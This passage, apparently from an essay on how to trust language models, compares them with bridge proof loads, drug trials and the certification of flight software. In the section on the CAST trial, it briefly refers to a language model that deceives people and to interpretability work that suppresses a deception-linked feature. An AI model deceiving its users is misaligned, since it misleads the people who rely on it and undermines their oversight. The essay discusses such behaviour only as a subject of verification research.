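The other method was the proof load, a deliberately heavy load that engineers put on a finished bridge. A proof load can cover many lighter loads that nobody has tested, because the strain in a sound girder grows steadily with the load. For a weight P at the centre of a span of length L, the greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the girder, is

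M = P × L / 4

On a 30-foot span, 40 tons at the centre produces a bending moment of 300 ton-feet, and 20 tons produces 150. Beam theory also shows that 20 tons placed anywhere on the span bends no part of the girder more than the 40 tons did. One successful test therefore covers every position of every load up to 20 tons, far more than one successful answer from a language model can. But it covers only loads of the same kind, on a girder that has not weakened since.

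### The Dee Bridge

Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester passed its proof test in October 1846, when three linked trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it, according to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013). The bridge had three spans of about 98 feet each, nearly 10 feet longer than those of any earlier bridge of its type. Each girder consisted of three iron castings bolted end to end. Stephenson added wrought-iron bars to take some of the stretching force, but he couldn't calculate precisely how much they helped.

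The government's inspector, General Pasley, disliked this type of girder. According to the historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, Pasley virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working. There were also warnings at the site. Stephenson had to replace part of a cracked girder before the bridge was finished, and painters working underneath measured it sagging three to five inches as passenger trains crossed.

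On 24 May 1847 Stephenson had five inches of broken stone laid on the bridge to protect its timber from hot cinders, after fires on other bridges. Six trains had crossed safely that day. The next was on the last span at about 6:15 p.m. when the driver felt the rails sink. He opened the steam and got the engine across, but the carriages fell into the river and five people died. Five days later the *Illustrated London News* still reported that the girders had "seemed well adapted to sustain an immense weight", according to a transcript from the University of Liverpool.

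At the inquest Stephenson argued that the train had left the rails and struck the girder sideways, and other eminent engineers agreed with him. Henry Robertson, an engineer who did not, calculated the strain on the two girders that carried the track. The table uses his figures from Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge*, all converted to the equivalent load at the centre of the span. (The transcript garbles some of the numbers, and these are the ones that make his sums work.)

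| Tons at the centre | Before the ballast | After the ballast |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and rails | 9.65 | 9.65 |
| Engine and tender | 32 | 32 |
| Ballast | 0 | 12.5 |
| Total load | 41.65 | 54.15 |
| Load that would break both girders | about 112 | about 112 |
| Safety factor | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Robertson said that engineers normally allowed a third or a quarter of the breaking load, so the bridge was overloaded by that rule even before Stephenson added the stone. But by his figures, which left out the girders' own weight, it should still have carried twice its load. Robertson attributed the difference to vibration and the pounding of the engine, which he said nobody could calculate accurately.

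The proof test was no better guide. Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR Skew Bridge at Hanwell* notes that, according to the official report, the bridge had already carried as much weight as it did on the day it fell. One explanation is that it had weakened. According to Velez's summary of its report, the royal commission that followed found that cast iron usually held under a still load but tended to break after fewer than 900 repeated bendings. If six trains a day was typical, about 1,200 had crossed the bridge since November, spread over two tracks.

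The bars probably did harm too. According to Grace's Guide, Stephenson's design attached them above the ends of the girder, so when a train pulled them tight they bent the girder further. The foundry had also tested the girders with the weight placed evenly, but the real deck rested on one side of each girder and twisted it. Later investigators disagree about how much each cause contributed, and some also blame an ornamental moulding that concentrated the strain at a sharp corner.

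The jury found, without needing to settle the mechanism, that the girder had been too weak for fast trains and that over 100 bridges of similar design, in use or under construction, were all more or less unsafe. The Commissioners of Railways then asked the companies for details of their iron bridges, and the three volumes of returns are in The National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*. This was a sensible use of behavioural evidence, because one collapse and a known similarity of design gave people reason to distrust bridges that were still standing.

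### Tacoma Narrows

The Dee girders broke under a familiar kind of load, but the engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had not accounted for the dynamic effects of wind that destroyed it. The suspension bridge, designed by Leon Moisseiff, opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide and 8 feet deep. It collapsed on 7 November in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

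For a heavy, wide deck, engineers could treat the wind as a steady sideways push that grows with the square of the wind's speed. By that calculation, a 42-mile-an-hour wind pushes less than a fifth as hard as a 100-mile-an-hour wind, so a deck that can resist the stronger wind should have no trouble with the weaker one.

A light, narrow deck twists, which changes the angle at which it meets the wind. The force of the wind then rises and falls in time with the twisting and can add energy to it, while friction in the structure takes energy out. The motion dies away if friction removes more energy than the wind adds. If the wind adds more, the swings grow until something breaks or the wind changes. At 1 per cent growth per swing, they double in size in about 70 swings. A static calculation can't show this because it leaves out motion. Making the deck stronger against a sideways push wouldn't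 necessarily have helped.

Petroski describes how John Roebling, in the nineteenth century, studied the suspension bridges that wind had destroyed and added diagonal cables to check any motion. He worked from the record of failures, without a theory of the motion. Twentieth-century designers could calculate much more, and they dropped the cables as redundant. Decks became narrower and shallower through the 1930s, and by the end of the decade several bridges were moving unexpectedly. Engineers added cables again, but they disagreed about where to put them.

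### Extending a successful design

In his 1977 doctoral thesis and an article with his adviser, A. C. Walker, Paul Sibly argued that large bridges had collapsed when engineers extended a successful form to new conditions. The table shows his four main cases, with details from Petroski and Velez.

| Bridge | Form | What was new or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron bars | Spans nearly 10 feet beyond precedent |
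| Tay, 1879 | Iron truss | Much too low an estimate of the wind |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | A main span almost 100 feet longer than the record |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | A very slender deck, with no allowance for motion in the wind |

The collapses came about 30 years apart. In 1970, two steel box-girder bridges fell during construction, one in Wales and one in Melbourne. Firth, in *Learning from history*, notes that many designers had taken up the box girder in the 1960s, when it was still fairly new. Based on the 30-year spacing, Petroski expected another failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge. No such failure occurred, and he instead counted two footbridges that authorities had to close because they swayed so badly, which is a generous reading of his prediction.

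Sibly's idea that extending a form can lead to failure is more convincing than the 30-year cycle, but it rests on a few famous collapses, so it can't show how often extension leads to failure. Stephenson extended much further at the Britannia Bridge, and that bridge stood. The Tay Bridge also fits the idea poorly, because it was long overall but none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its problems were a bad assumption about wind and, according to the president of the court of inquiry, poor design, construction and maintenance.

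The footbridges failed despite careful testing. Before the Solferino footbridge in Paris opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous movement. It still swayed on its first day, and so did London's Millennium Bridge the following year. The American steel construction institute (AISC 2006) explains that designers had assumed pedestrians only push a bridge downwards, but people also push slightly sideways with each step. When a bridge started to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse.

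More calculation of the usual kind would not have helped, because nobody had included the sideways force. Joachim Scheer, who wrote a large survey of failed bridges, likewise concluded that among structural failures in general there is "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation" (quoted in The Happy Pontist, *Failed Bridges*, 2010).

### What carries over to language models

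Both the safety factor and the proof load depend on a small piece of theory, which is that doubling the weight on a sound girder roughly doubles the strain. An engineer can know this without understanding fatigue. Prompts can't be ranked in a similar way. A model may solve a very difficult mathematics problem and then give a wrong dose for a common painkiller, and the agents in the Princeton tests often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. Passing a hard prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass an easier one. A proof load is useful because it is heavier than ordinary traffic, but the hospital has to test the model on questions that resemble the ones its staff will ask.

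The best candidate for a measure of load is probably the length of a task, as in METR's time horizons. Suppose a model with a 10-hour horizon, and so an even chance at a 10-hour task, completes a task of t hours with probability

1 / (1 + t/10)

A firm that applied the bridge-builder's factor of 4 would give the model tasks of 2.5 hours, and the model would fail at one in five. To reach 99 per cent success, the firm would need a factor of 99, which would limit the model to tasks of about six minutes. The true curve may well be steeper than this invented one, but nobody has established a margin that makes failure rare, and two tasks of the same length can differ in every other way. Businesses use language models without an accepted safety factor, whereas Victorian engineers held back from steel while they lacked an official working stress for it.

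Stephenson added ballast to a working bridge to protect it from fire, which made it more likely to collapse, and he didn't test it again. A supplier that updates a model to correct one fault can introduce another in the same way, as OpenAI did when it combined several apparently useful changes in GPT-4o. Repeated use fatigues iron but not a model's weights, so last month's error rate is still good evidence if the weights, instructions and questions stay the same.

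The Paris dancers show how simulated use can mislead. They followed a fixed beat, while the opening-day crowd adjusted its steps to the bridge's movement. OpenAI's replayed conversations have a similar limit because the people in them can't react to the new model's reply.

### Michael Jordan's comparison

In a 2018 essay, four years before ChatGPT, the statistician and computer scientist Michael I. Jordan compared AI with early bridge-building. He wrote that people had put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some had fallen with tragic results. He thought people were now similarly building large systems that make decisions from data, without the engineering discipline such systems needed.

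Jordan's main example was a prenatal ultrasound. A doctor told him and his wife that white spots on the image raised the risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the evidence came from a study that used an older, lower-resolution machine, and concluded that the spots were probably just noise picked up by the newer one. Doctors had extended a successful test to a new machine without checking that the test still worked, which is the mistake Sibly found in bridges. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, agreed that many people had neglected to separate foundational understanding from engineering.

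One can reply that people also trusted bridges early, and that civil engineering became a discipline partly by studying the ones that fell. This resembles LeCun's argument from the steam engine but is a better argument about reliance, because the public already depended on the bridges. The history gives it some support. The Dee collapse led to experiments on repeated loads and an inventory of iron bridges, and Sutherland writes that by 1850 wrought iron had completely replaced cast iron for major new beams.

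But learning from failure was slow. Cast-iron railway bridges kept breaking, including one in Warwickshire in 1861 that killed two men and another in south London in 1891, after which Sir John Fowler recommended replacing the rest. Learning from failure also required failures that people could see and investigate. Captain Simmons, who examined the Dee wreck for the government, could drive a locomotive over the surviving girders and measure how far they bent. A wrong dose from a language model looks much like a right one, and a patient who is already ill may die without anyone suspecting the model's answer.

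Once a fault is discovered, software can be fixed faster than a bridge. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, while the railways took decades to replace their girders. But a faulty update can also reach hundreds of millions of people within two days, more than any bridge carries.

After the Dee collapse, the engineer Joseph Locke complained that public authorities demanded spans that engineers couldn't make entirely safe. Hansard's *Railway Accidents* records Sir George Clerk's reply in the House of Commons that engineers who doubted a bridge could be safe should have said so and declined to build it. A hospital can likewise refuse to let a language model recommend doses until there is adequate evidence, and still use it to draft letters that a doctor will read before they go out.

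## Medicines used without a known mechanism

Doctors and drug regulators decided long ago that the evidence for a medicine can be adequate without an explanation of how it works. Surgeons operate on anaesthetised patients every day, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium, although nobody fully understands how anaesthetics or lithium act on the brain.

### Anaesthetics and lithium

William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in 1846. *Windows to Consciousness* reports that more than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic. But it is still unclear which of the drugs' molecular targets matter most, according to *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*.

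Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in fat are more potent. As *Touch, light, wounding* recounts, they inferred that the drugs dissolve into the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disrupt them. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same correlation in a firefly protein that contained no fat, so the correlation couldn't show that membranes were the target. Researchers have since found that many anaesthetics act on the GABA-A receptor, while ketamine blocks a different one. They don't yet know how such different drugs all produce unconsciousness.

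Nineteenth-century doctors used lithium to treat gout. Psychiatrists began using it for mania in 1949, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1970, according to *Therapeutic Potential Effect of Glycogen Synthase Kinase 3 Beta (GSK-3β) Inhibitors*. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, a review from July 2026, still ranks it as the most effective mood stabiliser for preventing relapse and suicide.

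Researchers have proposed many mechanisms for lithium. It dampens the signalling molecule cyclic AMP, but *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* points out that if this were the main mechanism, drugs aimed more precisely at that pathway should work, and nobody has developed one. Another theory, that lithium deprives overactive nerve cells of inositol, dominated research for two decades. In 1996 two groups found that lithium blocks an enzyme called GSK-3β. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* notes that this enzyme acts on over a hundred other molecules, so knowing that lithium blocks it doesn't show which of the enzyme's effects steadies a patient's mood.

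Doctors manage both general anaesthesia and lithium treatment partly by monitoring the patient, which does not require knowing how the drugs work in the brain. An anaesthetist tracks breathing and blood pressure and adjusts the dose. A psychiatrist orders regular blood tests, because the toxic level of lithium is not far above the effective one.

### What regulators require

US law has required drug companies to provide evidence of safety since 1938. Since 1962 it has also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. It doesn't require a known mechanism. If a drug's mode of action is unknown, the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) requires the label to say so. The current Code has separate label headings for "Mechanism of action" and "Clinical Studies".

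### Why a randomised trial can do without an explanation

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatment by chance. Suppose half of 2,000 heart patients have a weakness that makes them tired but that no test can detect. Within a year, 20 per cent of the weak patients die, compared with 4 per cent of the others. A new drug has no effect, but doctors tend to give it to patients who seem energetic. The table compares the deaths when doctors choose who gets the drug with those in a randomised trial.

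| | Doctors choose | Chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weak patients among the 1,000 on the drug | 200 | about 500 |
| Deaths on the drug | 72 | about 120 |
| Deaths without the drug | 168 | about 120 |

A useless drug seems to more than halve the death rate when doctors choose who gets it, but random assignment makes the groups nearly balanced. In 95 per cent of draws, the drug group gets between 478 and 522 weak patients, and even 22 extra would add only three or four deaths. Random assignment also tends to balance every other cause of death, including those nobody has thought of, because the draw doesn't depend on any of them.

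Researchers can also calculate how large a difference chance might produce. If the drug does nothing, the same 240 patients would have died whichever group they were in, and the draw alone determines how many of them were taking it. The average is 120, and the typical deviation from it is

√(240 × ½ × ½ × 1,760/1,999) ≈ 7.3

where 1,760 is the number of survivors. About 95 per cent of draws would therefore put between 106 and 134 of the deaths in the drug group. If a trial found 90 deaths with the drug and 150 without, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 trials. The researchers could credit the drug without knowing how it works or what else kills these patients.

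Random assignment balances only the differences between patients that exist when the trial starts. If doctors then look after one group more carefully, the comparison is no longer fair. Researchers therefore often give a placebo, a dummy pill, to the group not taking the drug, and don't tell patients or doctors who is getting which.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these beats would reduce deaths from irregular heart rhythms (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

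According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave one of three drugs to 2,309 patients with few or no symptoms. Heart recordings showed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were then randomly assigned. The table shows outcomes over an average of ten months for patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, or to a matching placebo.

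| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 | 22 | 2.5 |

The drug group had 56 deaths and the other group had 22, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, each group would have had about 39 deaths, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 10,000 trials. The safety monitoring board reviewed the figures on 11 April 1989 and was surprised by them, according to the 1989 editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because too many patients on it died of heart problems in the first two weeks.

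The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as expected from the theory, but the assumption that this would save lives was wrong. The beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and the drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm in other ways. Without the trial, a doctor would have seen a patient's recording improve and, if the patient later died, would probably have blamed the heart disease.

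CAST is a strong argument against relying on a partial explanation, though a complete account of the heart would presumably have predicted the deaths. Researchers who suppress a feature linked to deception in a language model are in a similar position to the cardiologists. They can see that the feature is no longer active, but they still have to check whether the model deceives people less.

### What trials miss

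Trials are usually too small to find rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. The CAST researchers acknowledged they didn't know whether their results applied to other kinds of patients.

Even a partial explanation of how a drug works can help doctors predict its effects in patients whom no trial has included. Doctors know that lithium leaves the body through the kidneys, so they can expect it to build up in someone with kidney failure, even if no trial has enrolled such people.

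Regulators also monitor drugs after approval. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb malformations in thousands of babies, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 for doctors to report suspected side effects. Such schemes work best for unusual harms, because a doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

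### London's case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and about half the drugs that reach the final stage of trials fail, even though researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. London wrote that people expect experts to give reasons because they are thinking of fields unlike medicine, such as structural engineering, where experts know most of the relevant causes and can explain why a bridge will stand.

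London also argued that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. He concluded that where causal knowledge is this patchy, an AI system's tested accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. He called it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler, less accurate models in every case.

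London's critics accept that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with its output. Doctors may ignore or misread a system they don't understand, so a less accurate one that they do understand might save more lives. Some computer scientists also deny that explainable models have to be less accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can make the doctors who use it more accurate.

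These are objections to relying on accuracy alone, but London asked for more. He wanted developers to compare a system with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, restrict it to the tasks it had passed, and keep auditing it. Such a trial would reveal whether doctors ignore opaque systems. Comparing doctors who have the accurate system with doctors who have the readable one could then largely settle the dispute.

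One of London's own examples supports the case for explanation more than he allows. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. London says, correctly, that the network predicted something different from what doctors wanted to know. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Testing its accuracy on past records would only have confirmed the rating, whereas a doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers risk" would have questioned it immediately.

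### Trials of language-model assistants

Researchers have begun to run the kind of trial London asked for. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an assistant based on GPT-4o at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, typed their notes as usual. The assistant checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. (Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit.)

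The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the assistant and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or had needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the trial had randomised 103 officers rather than 9,691 patients, and randomising so few units can leave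 the groups quite uneven. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with the assistant and only 24 without. The favourable estimate therefore depends partly on the statistical adjustment as well as on the randomisation. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with almost the same tool. The later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the officers' notes. As in CAST, an intermediate measure improved without a clear improvement in patients' outcomes, though this trial showed no sign of harm. It may have been too small to detect a benefit to patients, since the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures.

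This may be partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases, and the experts judged 72 per cent of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. This supports London's critics' view that how people respond matters, but the trial didn't test whether better explanations would have changed the officers' minds.

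The gap between a model's performance and its users' was much wider in a study of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

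Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the group without the models, and they were no better than that group at choosing where to seek help. The transcripts suggest that users named fewer conditions partly because they often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations, and partly because many users left the condition out of their answers even when a model had mentioned it. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

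Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted this. Scores on medical exam questions did not. When a language model played the patient, it did better than real people at both tasks, and its results on each scenario showed no relationship to how often real people named a relevant condition. Developers can use replayed conversations to measure a model's responses, but this study suggests that they need real users to find out what people do with those responses.

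### When the treatment keeps changing

Lithium is an element, so a trial from the 1970s tested the same substance that patients take today. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, nearly 16 months later. Four days after publication, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had announced the change in January, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). The Kenyan results appeared in June 2026, over 11 months after the last patient enrolled. By then OpenAI was offering business customers GPT-5.5 Instant, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, though developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

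Even the version tested in Kenya is uncertain. The paper identifies it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began on 22 April, so either the date is wrong or the model changed partway through. It would be a serious problem in a drug trial if the investigators couldn't identify which compound the first patients had taken. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

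A company that copies an existing drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials. It shows that its tablets deliver the same substance into the blood at about the same rate, and regulators infer that the effect will be the same. This inference relies on a small piece of theory about how drugs work. Developers of language models have no equivalent shortcut for a new model, which they release because it behaves differently from the old one. A new version can look better in tests and still be worse in use, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

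A drug has stated uses, but people can ask a language model almost anything. London's rule that a system should do only the tasks it has been tested on and passed would suit a tool that checks doses, but it would exclude most of what people do with ChatGPT. Even within primary care, Agweyu and colleagues had trouble choosing a measure, because no disease-specific measure would capture what a general-purpose assistant does.

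One advantage of software is that trials can be cheap and quick. The Kenyan assistant cost about four cents per patient, and the researchers enrolled everyone in under three months. A chain of clinics could run a permanent randomised comparison, testing each new model against the last. It would detect large changes in common outcomes, but not small differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect those. At their pace, enrolling that many would take nearly two and a half years, longer than GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT.

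## Flight software and driverless cars

Flight software has to fail far less often than any trial could measure. US guidance for airliners calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation authorities examine how developers wrote and checked the software instead of trying to measure its failure rate before it flies. Driverless cars pose a milder version of the same problem. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven enough miles to measure some of its failure rates on the road.

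### Too rare to test

The billion-hour target is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that if one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets it, there is still about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems. (The target formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers put numbers on the other risks.)

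Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't save enough time. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

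Testers can also fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. To reach the target, testers would have had to remove faults so rare that finding the last one alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Common faults show up first, so progress slows as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to restart the record of failure-free running after each fix.

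Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a formula. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without failure, the software has an even chance of getting through a second year, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of running for a billion hours without failing. To conclude more, the observer needs good reasons to trust the software before the test begins. One reason might be that the developer's methods have always worked. But by a similar calculation, ten successes out of ten justify only an 11 in 12 probability that the next product will succeed.

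Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a requirement that testing can check or give up on measuring the failure rate, and they liked neither option. Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the problem by designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor also needed separate protection.

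Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts were then whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program marking the answers was correct. OpenAI's replayed conversations raise the same two doubts.

### What certifiers check instead

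The main standard for airliner software, DO-178C, sets no numerical failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of prediction "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard instead gives developers a list of tasks, which is longer for software whose failure could do more harm.

For software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they have to account for any code that no requirement calls for. The code should also give the same output for the same input within a known time.

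Developers then have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot or a maintenance switch commands it. These three conditions have eight combinations. The standard requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen combinations are enough. For 20 conditions, developers might need 21 tests instead of over a million. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler want designers to go further and keep a critical system simple enough for mathematical proof.

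These practices are sensible, but nobody has good figures for how much they help. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry wasn't collecting such evidence, even on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Checking code against its requirements also can't correct a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The code largely did what its specification called for. Airliners with computerised controls have an excellent record overall, but pilots, maintenance and accident investigation all contribute to it, so it doesn't show how much software certification contributes.

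A neural network fits this scheme badly. The program that runs one is short and repetitive, and nearly all of it executes on every input, so a single prompt could achieve almost complete code coverage of a language model. The model's behavior depends on its weights, and nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement.

Aviation regulators have started with limited uses of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 covers neural networks that assist people or work alongside them and whose weights stay fixed in service. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. In November 2025 it released its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep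 learning, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. Neither approach is close to allowing a general-purpose language model to control an aircraft.

Verification is more promising for small networks with a narrow job. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed how hard verification is in general, but they also proved several properties of experimental networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. Each network had only five inputs and 300 units.

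### Programs that fail together

Aircraft designers also rely on redundancy, carrying several flight computers so that one can fail without harm. If three computers vote, and each fails independently with probability p on a given calculation, the majority fails with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, that is 3 in a trillion, or about one failure in 100 million hours for a system that makes one calculation a second. Butler and Finelli point out that without the assumption of independence, the same p is compatible with a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 each hour.

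Parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies can fairly be assumed to wear out independently. If all three computers run the same program, however, they all contain the same programming mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write their own programs from the same specification. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed for long enough, the system disconnected itself and the crew could land without it.

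In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked 28th program.

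The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 1 in 1,400. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million tests. Joint failures occurred on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and two of those tests caused eight programs to fail.

Some mistakes were easy for different programmers to make. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Having similar teachers doesn't seem to explain the joint failures, since the shared faults the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities.

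Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by people with nothing in common can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but all their failures are among the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. They then fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

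Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and they didn't claim that redundancy is useless. Their result shows that engineers can't assume the full benefit of redundancy. Measuring its actual benefit is hard when the programs are very reliable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent ones would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

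### Language models that share mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so the method was rare. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are trying it again. The early results resemble those of 1986. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models for 224 problems, in five programming languages. The models frequently failed on the same inputs. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and no group of models did better than the best single model. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

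The same pattern appears outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those that 349 models gave to about 12,000. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
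|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

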